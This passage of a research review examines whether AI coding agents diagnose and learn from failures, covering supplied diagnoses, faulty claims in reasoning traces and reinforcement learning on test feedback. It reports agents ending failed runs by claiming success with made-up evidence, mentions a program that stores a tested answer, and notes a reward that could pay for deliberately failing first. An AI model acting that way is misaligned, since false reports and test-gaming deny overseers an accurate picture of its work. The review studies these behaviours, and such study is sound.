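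Tamoyan and colleagues checked whether the locations simply came from file paths in the bug reports. With those paths masked, Qwen3-235B's top choice recovered an average of 80.0% of the correct files, down from 81.3%. With the paths masked and no access to the project, it still recovered 57.9%, which they attribute mainly to familiarity with these well-known projects. Its tools therefore added about 22 points. The check measured only the choice of file, not whether the root cause in the finding was right.

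### When any diagnosis will do

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, whose robot experiments were described earlier, found that guidance from another episode worked almost as well as guidance from the episode being repaired. Its main experiment also tested guidance for a different kind of failure. It began with 252 programs by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder that had failed to make a simulated arm lift or stack cubes. After each failure, simple rules assigned one of 14 labels, such as "object not lifted", and a lookup table supplied a short diagnosis and matching instructions. For this label, the instructions were to lift the object after grasping it and never to end with the object still on the table. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one, and the simulator restarted from the original scene.

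| Added to the prompt | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| nothing (blind resampling) | 68.3% |
| instructions for the observed failure | 85.3% |
| instructions for a different failure | 86.1% |
| one fixed set of instructions per task | 86.1% |
| rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |

The instructions clearly helped, even when they didn't match the failure. The 95% interval for the difference between matched and mismatched instructions runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points, so matching may give a modest benefit, but not one as large as FORECAST's. Extra text alone didn't cause the gain, since repeating the existing rules did worse than adding nothing.

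The same fixed instructions also helped when they were included from the start, before anything had failed. On 700 new scenes, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, though other wording in the prompt changed too, so the instructions may not account for the whole increase. After six attempts, this approach had solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% for feedback chosen after each failure, a difference that could be due to chance.

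General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. In another task, the arm had to hold a nut by its rim to place it on a peg, but the instructions for a failed grasp were to grasp the object at its center. The arm recovered from 97.5% of failures with blind resampling, 82.5% with these instructions, and 62.5% with feedback from other episodes of the same task. The experiment included only 40 failures, but as with MiniMax-M2.5, matched feedback worked better than mismatched feedback and worse than no feedback.

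### Why the results differ

The robot and FORECAST experiments had opposite results because the mismatched diagnoses had more in common with the correct ones in the robot experiment. Every program for lifting a cube has to make the robot move to the cube, grasp it, lift it and keep hold of it. A reminder about any of these steps therefore applies to every attempt, even if the last program failed at a different step. The feedback also accumulated over the retries, so a model with mismatched instructions could soon have reminders about several steps. In FORECAST, a chain from one Django bug describes conditions and calls that usually have nothing to do with the next bug.

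The robot feedback was also much less detailed. A label chosen from 14 conveys at most log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits of information about the failure, while a FORECAST chain contains up to ten facts, each tied to a particular place in a large project. The labels didn't contain a precise diagnosis, so they could hardly have shown the value of one.

On a few repeated tasks, then, feedback after a failure may just be a slow way to give the model instructions it could have had from the start. On varied tasks, where one failure has little in common with the next, the specific facts of each failure matter. We could test this explanation by giving the robot models a detailed record of either their own failed run or another run, and comparing the results. A FORECAST experiment could also include a fixed guide to each project, to see how much general advice helps.

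### Using a diagnosis and producing one

These experiments mostly test whether a model can use a diagnosis it didn't produce. FORECAST's chains come from software that traces the developers' tests, and SHERLOC's findings usually come from a larger model than the one making the repair. In the human-explanation experiment described earlier, GPT-4 made better use of people's diagnoses than of its own.

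The size of the gain is indirect evidence of how well agents diagnose failures on their own. If an agent could already work out everything in the chain, supplying the chain would add nothing. RepairAgent could run the failing tests and had to state and revise hypotheses about the bug, yet the chain doubled the number of tasks it solved with Haiku 4.5 and more than tripled it with Qwen3.5.

A separate diagnosis from a model of similar ability seems to help much less. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the SHERLOC findings, Qwen3-Coder-30B did slightly worse with SWE-agent (44.7% to 43.8%) and clearly worse with OpenHands (49.4% to 42.2%). Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a model diagnosing the fault for itself. The smaller localizer named a correct file in 78.6% of tasks, barely more often than the repair model did alone.

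But an agent that receives a chain still has to do some of the diagnosis. Smytzek and colleagues inspected the chains for their 100 sampled patches and found that about half contained nothing near the fault, so the agents had to find the faulty code themselves from the facts in those chains.

A good diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair, either. Even with findings that GPT-5.2 wrote after seeing the reference patch, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved only 64.6% of its tasks with SWE-agent. Some of the remaining failures are unrelated to understanding the bug. In OpenHands, without findings, Qwen3-Coder-Next produced no patch in 26.6% of tasks.

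Like the localization tests, the repair-agent studies don't test a model on its own faults, and their diagnoses arrive before the agent's first attempt. The robot study starts from the model's own failures, but its main conditions hide the failed program. When that study showed the model its failed program and asked for an edit, recovery fell to 21.4%, even with the matched instructions. Both the prompt's content and the request changed, so anchoring may not be the only cause. A direct test would compute a chain for a model's own failed program and compare it with another program's chain, with no chain, and with blind resampling.

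Such a test should also include stronger models. SHERLOC's gains were smallest for the models that already solved the most tasks, and FORECAST's results come from two models with extended reasoning turned off.

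## Do agents act on the reasons they write down?

A coding agent usually writes down a reason before it edits a program. If the reason led to the edit, it would be direct evidence that the agent diagnosed the bug. But the agent might have made the same edit without that reason.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations on one task. For the faulty `sum_to`, it might contain these steps:

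| Step | Written reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The loop may stop before n. If so, `sum_to(1)` will return 0. | Run `sum_to(1)` | 0 |
| 2 | The loop leaves out n. | Change `range(1, n)` to `range(1, n + 1)` | File saved |
| 3 | The failing test should now pass. | Run the test | Passed |

Although this looks like diagnosis, the model may have been about to write the usual `range(1, n + 1)` anyway and produced a plausible reason to go with it. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents maintain an internal representation of the program that covers both their past and future edits. An edit may therefore be partly determined before the model writes a reason for it.

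Researchers need to check separately whether the written reason is correct and whether the patch depends on it, because a false reason can still guide the edit and a true one can have no effect.

### Checking 76,537 claims

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, tried to do both. They gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to four reasoning models: Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, both in their 27-billion-parameter versions, and DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4.1-Flash. All four have open weights, which matters because commercial developers usually hide their models' full reasoning. Of the 400 runs, 212 solved the task and 188 ended in an incorrect patch.

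GPT-5.6-Luna first split the reasoning into single claims that someone could check against the task description, the original code or a library's documentation. It left out plans and open questions. The claims made up only 18.5% of the reasoning text, but an average run contained 191 of them.

An agent using the same model then checked every claim. It worked in a fresh copy of the original project, where it could read the code, run tests and look up documentation. It couldn't see the patch or the final test results, so it didn't know whether the run had succeeded. It refuted 11.2% of the claims. Two researchers reviewed 896 of these refutations and agreed with 86.3%, which puts the share of faulty claims at 9.6%. The true share may be higher because nobody searched for faulty claims that the agent had missed.

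| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Refuted by the agent | Linked to a defect in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 69 |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 61 |
| Whether a fix would work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 50 |
| Where the existing code falls short | 2.3% | about 11% | 2 |

The models interpreted their instructions more accurately than they interpreted the code. Only 11.3% of the confirmed faulty claims (calculated from the other figures) referred to something that didn't exist or to the wrong object. More often, the models named a real function but misdescribed what it did.

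In one run, the program had to handle fields named `ITEM1.EMAIL`, `ITEM2.EMAIL` and so on. The agent wrote that the existing code already mapped every such field, but it mapped only the first two. An agent acting on this claim would not add code for a third address, and the patch this agent submitted was incorrect. Its actions showed none of the usual signs of trouble, such as repeated commands or an untested fix, but anyone who compared the claim with the mapping code could have found the mistake.

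A faulty claim in a run is a poor predictor of failure, because 96.7% of the successful runs also contained at least one. The average run contained 191 claims, about a tenth of them wrong, so a run with none would be surprising. Failed runs contained more faulty claims than successful ones (25.2 against 17.9), but mostly because they contained more claims. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others didn't, the share of faulty claims was 1.9 percentage points higher in the failed runs (95% interval −0.2 to 4.0).

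### From a false claim to a defect

Wang and colleagues divided the 188 incorrect patches between two researchers. For each patch, the researcher wrote a correction that made it pass every test, then read all of the agent's reasoning to look for false claims that could explain part of what needed correcting. They found 182 such claims in 127 of the patches. Most faulty claims were not linked to a defect in this way. In a hand-checked sample of failed runs, only 17 of 452 confirmed faulty claims were.

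The researchers then replayed each run up to the moment before the agent submitted its patch. They sent a message that corrected one claim and asked the agent to revise the patch accordingly. The new patch fixed the linked defect in 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), including every replay with the two newer models.

In one replay, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was working on a tool that manages iptables, the Linux firewall. Firewall rules belong to lists called chains. The model had claimed that whenever a search for a rule failed, the tool also had to check whether the rule's chain existed. This check is necessary only for user-defined chains, because chains such as `INPUT` are built in. After the message explained this distinction, the model removed the check for built-in chains and solved the task.

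Correcting a single claim solved the task in only 11.5% of cases. Correcting all the linked claims together solved 22 of the 188 failed runs (11.7%), which would raise the models' average success rate from 53.0% to 58.5%.

Often, another defect remained. In other cases, the agent fixed a real defect that the tests didn't cover. One task was to reserve certain tags in NodeBB, a forum program, for privileged users. When considering whether capitalization should matter, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote, "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. The correction closed this security hole, but no additional test passed.

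The researchers traced two thirds of the incorrect patches to faulty claims, but when they corrected all the linked claims, only 37 of those 127 patches passed more tests than before. This weakens the finding, because in the other 90 patches a faulty claim may explain something wrong with the patch without explaining why the run failed.

### What the replays establish

The replays are causal evidence because the history before the message stays the same. If the agent changes its patch in the way the correction implies, the message is the likely cause. Simply comparing runs with and without faulty claims couldn't establish this, since harder tasks may produce both more false claims and more failures. The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 in the original patches, so the agents were unlikely to be fixing the defects by chance while rewriting everything.

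Wang and colleagues conclude that the faulty claims caused the defects. That is plausible, but the replays test a different effect. Let h be the run up to the point where the agent makes a false claim c, let c* be the true version, and let D be the event that the final patch has the defect. The claim contributed to the defect if

P(D | h, c) > P(D | h, c*).

To test this, an experimenter could replace c with c* where it first appears and let the agent continue from there. But an agent that restarts from an early step may write a very different patch, which would be hard to compare with the original. Wang and colleagues therefore let the agent finish its patch with c in its history, then told it c* and asked for a revision.

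The late correction is a hint. It gives the agent a true fact and picks out which of about 25 faulty claims in a typical failed run to correct. It also arrives when the patch is nearly finished, so the agent can act on it with a small edit. Even if the agent in the e-mail example had left the mapping unchanged for some other reason and written its false claim afterwards, it could still have fixed the patch once someone told it that the code mapped only two fields. So the replays are better evidence that agents can use a correct diagnosis, as the experiments with supplied diagnoses also found, than that their own false statements caused their errors.

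Two control messages would make the result easier to interpret. A placebo would ask the agent to check its patch again without mentioning any fact, and a mismatched correction would address a false claim that the patch didn't depend on. A placebo might fix some of the same defects, but it probably wouldn't fix them 89% of the time. Having someone else judge the results would also help, because the same researcher linked each claim to a defect and decided whether the replay had fixed it.

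For self-repair, the study's biggest limitation is that it excludes claims about the agent's own edits, because no one can check them against the original code. An agent makes such claims when it diagnoses its own failed attempt, for example "my last change broke the parser". The results therefore concern how well agents understand a task and the existing code, and only indirectly how well they learn from a failure.

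### True reasons, wrong edits

In the other 61 incorrect patches, the researchers found no false claim that they could link to a defect. Some of these patches went wrong during editing. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly planned to move a function into a new file. It deleted the function from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it to the new file. Qwen3.6 wrote a new file by hand in patch format and declared 77 lines when there were 81, so the submitted file was cut short.

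Obvious mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its next action seem to be rare. In a 2025 study of three agents, Bouzenia and Pradel found them in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, according to a summary in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). But the mismatches were strongly associated with failure. In a run of dozens of steps, even a low rate can produce one that ruins the patch.

*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, a tool that looks for this kind of mismatch. It reconstructs the reasons for a repair from the trajectory and checks whether the patch carries them out. The reconstruction leaves out detours and abandoned hypotheses, so it is tidier than the agent's own account. Even if a patch matches the reconstruction, the agent may have reached that patch in another way.

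Small models have a much wider gap between reasoning and code. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four code models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ functions from public requirements documents, and required three to six steps of reasoning before each function. They then took the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, such as making sure an input wasn't empty, and looked for any check in the code.

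The search found no check in 66.5% of these functions when the prompt was ordinary, and in 50.1% when it asked for secure code. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B explained that a function should parse a web page and scan it for harmful content, then wrote a function that contained only comments and `return true`.

The reasoning still gave some information about the code. With the secure prompt, 49.9% of functions had a recognised check if their reasoning mentioned one, compared with 16.7% if it didn't. The search could miss an unusual check or count one unrelated to the reasoning, and nobody reviewed this measure by hand. Mahmud and colleagues ran two rounds of repair using compiler errors but did not analyse the reasoning the models wrote during repair. The gap they found therefore applies to first attempts by small models, and it could be larger or smaller when a model explains a failure.

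### When the patch differs from the reference

Another approach is to compare the agent's patch with the developers' patch. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) did this for three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, on two versions of SWE-bench. More than 90% of the successful patches changed every file in the developers' patch, but only about 27% changed every function in it. Failed patches also changed the right files in 59% to 81% of cases. On one of the two benchmarks, OpenHands's failed patches changed the same functions as the developers' patch as often as its successful ones did.

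It would be a mistake to reject an agent's explanation just because the agent changed a different function than the developers did. One bug made SymPy, a mathematics library, divide polynomials incorrectly. SWE-agent suggested that the program was using whole-number division where it needed fractions, and added a check that kept the original number type whenever the simplified value didn't equal the original. The developers had changed a different function, but SWE-agent's patch passed the tests.

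OpenHands and Prometheus reproduced the same bug but attributed it to how SymPy handled symbols. Their edits produced new errors, which they tried to fix with more code, and neither reconsidered its original assumption. All three agents seem to have acted on their reasons, but only SWE-agent's reasons led to a working patch.

In another case, the reasoning was right but the repair still failed. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was checking files that the user had told it to ignore. Prometheus correctly concluded that Pylint was applying the ignore rules too late, but reached a limit before it wrote a patch. SWE-agent also reasoned correctly, but its first edit made Pylint ignore every file. Majgaonkar and colleagues drew these cases from tasks that only one of the three agents had solved, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

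A reason can also be partly right. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 12 tasks that needed only a short fix but that all 19 agents had failed. The best agent found the correct file every time, but in ten tasks it misjudged which part of the program should change or how far the change should go. One bug was in Matplotlib, which draws charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution setting. It was saving the doubled value, so the setting doubled again each time someone reopened the chart. The agent understood that the value was doubling and edited four files to stop the doubling. The developers kept the doubling and changed three lines so that Matplotlib saved the original value.

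Automatic labels for failed runs rarely separate these possibilities. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sorted the failed runs in a large collection of agent trajectories by what the software had recorded.

| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Patch quality: the tests ran, but at least one still failed | 75.7% |
| No valid patch | 13.2% |
| Search or localization: the patch covered only part of the bug | 8.7% |
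| Problem with the test environment | 2.4% |

Liang and colleagues report that most patches in the first group seemed to be in the right part of the program, but this doesn't show that the agents usually found the fault and then fixed it badly. A patch that fails a test may come from a wrong diagnosis, an incomplete one or a simple coding mistake. The categories don't depend on the agent's reasoning, so we can't tell from them which of these occurred.

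### Signs of diagnosis in a trajectory

In the `sum_to` example, the agent predicts that `sum_to(1)` will return 0 and tests the prediction before editing. If the function had returned 1, the agent would have had a reason to look for the bug elsewhere. A prediction like this is better evidence than an explanation written after the test, because the result could have contradicted it.

It is also promising when an agent drops a hypothesis because the evidence goes against it. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.8 assumed that a library would treat version 5.4 as equal to version 5.4.0. Its own check failed, and it corrected the assumption before the patch could depend on it. Wang and colleagues give examples of such recoveries but don't count them. Agents can also be wrong to drop a hypothesis. In one of Mehtiyev and Assunção's 12 unsolved tasks, the agent abandoned a correct fix.

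We can't tell these cases apart by actions alone. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,000 trajectories into graphs of actions and searched them for signs of inefficiency, including edits that the agent later reversed and series of failed edits to the same file. In the longest series, an agent tried 183 edits and never succeeded. Both signs appeared more often in failed runs but also occurred in successful ones.

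Some repeated failed edits happen only because the agent misquoted the text to be replaced, so they don't necessarily show a lack of diagnosis. Reversed edits are harder to interpret. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 changed a file, saw tests fail and restored the original. Liu and colleagues count this as an inefficiency, but a careful programmer would do the same after learning that a hypothesis was wrong. The agent's reasoning might show whether that happened here, but the graphs don't include it.

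In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels for the trajectories, and two people then reviewed each failed run. The study covers 1,794 runs by seven models on command-line tasks, and 1,184 of the runs failed. The most common cause of failure, at 30.7%, was an assumption that the agent hadn't checked. In one run, the computer reported `sudo: not found`, meaning that the program `sudo` wasn't installed. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and created it elsewhere.

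Many agents acted on a wrong diagnosis for a long time. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem after the point from which no run recovered. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps taken after that point. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success and citing made-up evidence.

Zhao and colleagues also found that agents responded to at least one error signal before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful agents may make better use of feedback, but many of the failed runs may also have given the agent nothing to respond to in time. In a typical failed run, recovery had become impossible by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. The annotators also knew how each run had ended, which could have affected their judgment of when recovery became impossible.

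### Habits that resemble diagnosis

An agent may follow a careful procedure because its prompt tells it to. In *SWE-Next*, agents ran a script to reproduce the bug in 90.3% of successful runs and 67.2% of failed ones, but the prompt had encouraged them to do so. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks. Each agent waited about the same number of steps whether the task was simple or complex, so the delay seems to be a fixed habit. Stronger models may have both better habits and a better chance of writing the correct patch.

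*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found similar regularities in 143,209 trajectories. Agents with almost the same success rate worked in different ways, and the differences held across projects and programming languages. A pattern in a trajectory may therefore reveal more about which agent produced it than about whether the agent diagnosed a particular fault.

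Long runs aren't necessarily a sign of aimless retrying, because agents also take more steps on harder tasks. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents. But when the researchers compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown that testing a prediction or dropping a hypothesis is a valid sign that an agent is diagnosing the bug. Researchers could test this by changing the result the agent sees after it makes a prediction and checking whether its next edit changes too. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compares the structure of successful and failed trajectories but leaves human-validated causes of failure and intervention experiments to future work.

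Liu and colleagues tested a small intervention in which software monitored SWE-agent and sent it a message when it repeated itself, skipped a stage or stayed in one stage too long. They tried this with three models on 86 cases in which the agent had repeatedly had such problems. The success rate rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points across the models, and the total number of solved cases rose from about 9 to 19. However, with the messages, one successful run was enough for a case to count as solved, while without them the agent had to succeed in every repeated run that had shown the problem. The messages contained no specific information about the bug, so any real improvement came from interrupting an unproductive routine rather than from supplying a diagnosis.

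## Does training on test results teach models to use feedback?

Developers can also train a model inside the repair loop, so that it practises on its own failures. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software gives each run a score called a reward, and training makes the choices in high-reward runs more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final program passes its tests.

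### What an outcome reward pays for

When models are trained on test results, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a fix based on feedback. If a model misreads an error message, writes a wrong explanation and then happens to write the correct `range(1, n + 1)`, training reinforces the whole run, including the explanation. But models succeed more often when they use feedback, so over thousands of runs training should reinforce using feedback more than guessing.

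Suppose a model gets three attempts at a task, and its first attempt has a 20% chance of passing.

| What the model does | First attempt | Each retry | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its failed program | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Writes a different program, ignoring the feedback | 20% | 20% | 1 − 0.8³ = 49% |
| Uses the feedback | 20% | 40% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.6² = 71% |
| Ignores the feedback but programs better | 34% | 34% | 1 − 0.66³ = 71% |

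The reward favours using feedback, since doing so raises the success rate from 49% to 71%. But a model that starts by repeating itself gains more (29 points) just by varying its retries, and a model that programs better can reach 71% without reading the feedback. A rising success rate during training could come from any of these changes.

### RLEF

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early and detailed test at Meta, reported in *RLEF*. They trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about 12,700 difficult programming competition problems from the CodeContests collection.

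In each run, the model wrote a Python program, and software ran it on the problem's public tests. If any failed, the model received the execution feedback and a request to try again. All its earlier programs and their feedback stayed in the prompt. The run ended when a program passed the public tests or after three attempts. The reward depended on how the last program did on hidden tests, so a program like D, which stores the tested answer, would have received no reward.

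The reward for each attempt was

R = r − β log(π(a | c) / ρ(a | c)).

Here, a is the attempt and c is everything in the prompt. The attempt has probability π under the trained model and ρ under the original model, so the second term discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the original. β was 0.05. The task reward r was 1 if the final program passed every test and −1 if it failed any. An attempt without valid code received a penalty of 0.2. Gehring and colleagues added this penalty because early models sometimes wrote invalid code in attempts before the last one, which a reward based only on the final program does nothing to prevent.

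The training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to predict the reward before each attempt, then credits the attempt with the difference between the prediction and the result. An attempt that succeeds when the predicted reward was low therefore gets a lot of credit, whether the model found the fault or got lucky.

The next table gives the share of the 165 test problems solved with a budget of three attempts at a temperature of 0.2. In the independent condition, the model wrote three programs without feedback, and only one of them counted toward the score.

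| Training | 8B, independent | 8B, with feedback | 70B, independent | 70B, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 10.5% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| Imitating successful runs | not reported | 10.0% | not reported | 27.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 9.9% | 10.9% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| RLEF | 9.5% | 16.0% | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback barely helped the 70B model and slightly hurt the 8B model. GPT-4o, which they also tested, did slightly worse with feedback too (24.3% against 25.3%). After RLEF, both Llama models did much better with feedback than with the same number of independent attempts. (The paper's text sometimes gives 38.0% instead of 40.1%, which would not change this conclusion.)

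RLEF made the 8B model worse at independent attempts, which exaggerates the benefit of feedback. But the trained model's 16.0% with feedback is also higher than the original model's 11.6% without it. The low temperature may also have hurt the independent condition, because three samples at 0.2 can be very similar. Gehring and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 1.0 with budgets of up to 100 attempts, and runs with feedback still did better. For the same total budget, runs of five attempts worked best, and runs of ten gave no further benefit.

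Some of the skill transferred to easier benchmarks with differently formatted feedback. On MBPP+, the 8B model's gain from using feedback instead of making independent attempts grew from 2.2 to 6.1 points. The 70B model's gain grew only from 3.3 to 4.6 points on MBPP+ and stayed at 1.8 on HumanEval+.

### Feedback from the wrong problem

To check whether the trained models were using the content of the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with mismatched feedback, which they call random feedback. For each problem, they took a known wrong solution to a different problem, ran it on that problem's public tests, and showed the model the resulting failure message. The run still stopped as soon as the model's own program passed the real public tests, so the model saw a failure message only when its program had failed, but the details in the message came from the other problem.

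With random feedback, the models corrected far fewer of their errors. Pass@1, which counts each run as one try, fell, and the drop was larger when the models had more attempts per run. Pass@10 fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues infer that a trained model given useless feedback goes back to sampling varied programs, some of which happen to be correct. Real feedback, they infer, lets it repair programs more reliably.

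The fall in pass@1 is good evidence that the models used the details in the feedback, but the small change in pass@10 is less informative. Suppose one run solves a problem 50% of the time with real feedback and 30% of the time with random feedback. Ten runs would then solve it 99.9% and 97.2% of the time. On problems like this, pass@10 would hardly change however the model used the random feedback. The small change does show that random feedback seldom stopped the models from solving a problem within ten runs if they could solve it with real feedback.

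The programs provide better evidence for varied sampling. The original models made very small edits and often returned the same program, despite a message pointing out the error. The trained models changed their programs much more between attempts.

The random messages may also have done harm. A trained model has learned to rely on failure messages, so a false expected output could lead it to change correct code. Findings from another task did similar harm in the SHERLOC experiments. A placebo that told the model only that its code had failed would have shown how much of the loss came from misleading messages.

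Only the trained models received random feedback, so the test shows that they used the details but doesn't measure how much of that ability came from training. If S is the success rate, the quantity we want is

[S_after(real) − S_after(placebo)] − [S_before(real) − S_before(placebo)].

The second bracket was probably small, since the original models so often repeated themselves, but nobody measured it.

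### More varied programs or better repairs?

RLEF could have raised success by improving the first attempt, making retries more varied or making them better targeted. We can estimate how much of the gain didn't depend on practising with feedback by looking at reinforcement learning on single attempts, which provides none. This training raised the 70B model's score in the repair loop from 27.5% to 32.9%, and training inside the loop added another 7.2 points. For the 8B model, single-attempt training accounted for only 0.4 of the total 5.5-point gain.

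The remaining gain still combines the effects of variety and targeted repair. Gehring and colleagues tried to separate them by training an 8B model that made three attempts without seeing test results. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, while the model trained with RLEF solved 16.0%. On the 117 validation problems, which they used to choose model settings, the solve rate rose from 8.9% before training to 12.2% without test results and 17.2% with RLEF. So practice at making several attempts explains some of the validation gain but almost none of the test gain.

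This comparison probably overstates the value of feedback. A model in the ordinary loop could stop after passing the public tests, but the model without feedback always had to write three programs and could replace a correct program with a wrong one. A cleaner comparison would stop both models by the same rule and withhold only the details of the test results from one of them.

If the models were diagnosing failures, we might also expect seeing more failing tests to help. Gehring and colleagues showed the trained models up to eight failures from a larger set of tests that included hidden ones. The 70B model improved on both sets of problems (37.5% to 40.4% and 38.0% to 41.2%), but the 8B model improved on one and got worse on the other. The improvements are hard to interpret because the feedback could reveal what the final tests would check.

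One of their example runs does look like diagnosis. The task was to find the largest remainder when dividing one number by another within a given range. The 70B model's first program used a formula that returned 13 instead of 12 for one input. Its second program tried every divisor and ran out of time. The third went back to a formula and corrected the faulty part. Each change fits the preceding message. But the researchers chose which run to show, and we don't know what the model would have written after a different message.

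### Rewarding a failure that leads to success

In the simplest training on several attempts, every attempt in a run gets the same final reward. *MURPHY* (2025) tries to give more credit to failures that produce useful feedback. During training, the model writes eight programs for each task and then eight repairs of each one that fails. A program's own reward, r, is the share of tests it passes. The main version of the method replaces this with

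credit = max(r, the highest credit of any of its repairs).

If a program passes 40% of the tests and one of its repairs passes them all, the failed program gets a credit of 1, the same as a program that was correct from the start. Training then makes programs with above-average credit more likely.

This rule doesn't measure whether the failure was informative. If every repair had a 20% chance of passing regardless of the feedback, at least one of eight would pass 83% of the time, and the failed program would get full credit. A second version averages the credits of the repairs, so it is less sensitive to one lucky success. It performed slightly worse for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and much worse for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

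*MURPHY* tested its models in a repair loop and reports higher final scores than earlier methods. A higher final score doesn't show that a model got better at using feedback, because its first attempts may also have improved. The next table gives an estimated recovery rate, which is the score increase after the first attempt divided by the share of tasks that the first attempt failed.

| Model and benchmark | Attempts | Untrained, first → final | MURPHY, first → final | Recovery rate, untrained / MURPHY |
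|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, MBPP | 3 | 43.5% → 53.9% | 44.7% → 62.0% | 19% / 31% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HumanEval | 3 | 74.2% → 80.1% | 79.7% → 86.6% | 23% / 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MBPP | 3 | 19.9% → 29.6% | 29.3% → 39.7% | 12% / 15% |
| OLMo 2 7B, HumanEval | 3 | 37.2% → 46.0% | 45.5% → 52.2% | 14% / 12% |
| Qwen3 4B, LiveCodeBench (hard) | 5 | 10.8% → 19.2% | 14.3% → 24.3% | 9% / 12% |

The smallest model became noticeably better at recovering from failure. For the other two, most of the improvement came on the first attempt. Simpler training with one reward per run gave the 1.7B model a recovery rate of 40% on HumanEval, higher than with MURPHY, although its first attempts were worse.

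The experiments used the same amount of training computation for both methods, but they didn't compare repair with independent attempts on the same budget or test random feedback. A model that has become a better programmer would also recover more often by starting again, so even the 1.7B result isn't clear evidence of diagnosis.

Another approach trains models to fix code without connecting the fix to the failure. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can recover from any failed program in one step, because whether the next program is correct depends only on the task. Their method, μCode, collects a model's attempts, trains a second model to score them, and picks the best program for each task. It then trains the first model to write that program at every stage, whatever went wrong before.

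The argument is sound for a programmer who already knows the solution. A model that can't yet produce the solution may need the failure to work out what to change. Because μCode pairs every failure on a task with the same answer, its training data provide little incentive to use the feedback. The results were mixed. Over three attempts without further selection, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score rose from 58.9% to 62.3% on MBPP but fell from 60.4% to 57.9% on HumanEval.

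### Learning to correct without test results

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave models no execution feedback. Their method, SCoRe, prompts the model to make a second attempt, with a note that the first might contain an error. The model has to determine whether to change anything.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to correct its mistakes. Its first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them did not widen, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. On the training tasks, that strategy can earn as much reward as learning to correct mistakes. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

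SCoRe counters it in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress,

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1. With α = 2, a wrong attempt followed by a correct one earns 3 in total, two correct attempts earn 2, and spoiling a correct program costs the model a point. Taken literally, this rewards a model for failing on purpose the first time. The results show little sign of that. On HumanEval, SCoRe's first attempts passed 52.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the original Gemini 1.0 Pro.

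SCoRe's second attempts passed 64.6% of the time, compared with 52.4% for its first attempts and 56.7% for the original model's second attempts. Blind resampling can't explain the increase between SCoRe's attempts. No test chose between the two programs, so a second draw from the same distribution would on average have passed at the same rate as the first. But the training might explain it, because the first stage improved only the second attempt, and the model may have shown more of its new skill there.

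A comparison on mathematics problems suggests that this accounts for part of the gain. Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained with SCoRe, scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. The same model trained only on single attempts scored 61.8%, so correction added 2.6 points over a well-trained single answer. Kumar and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for code.

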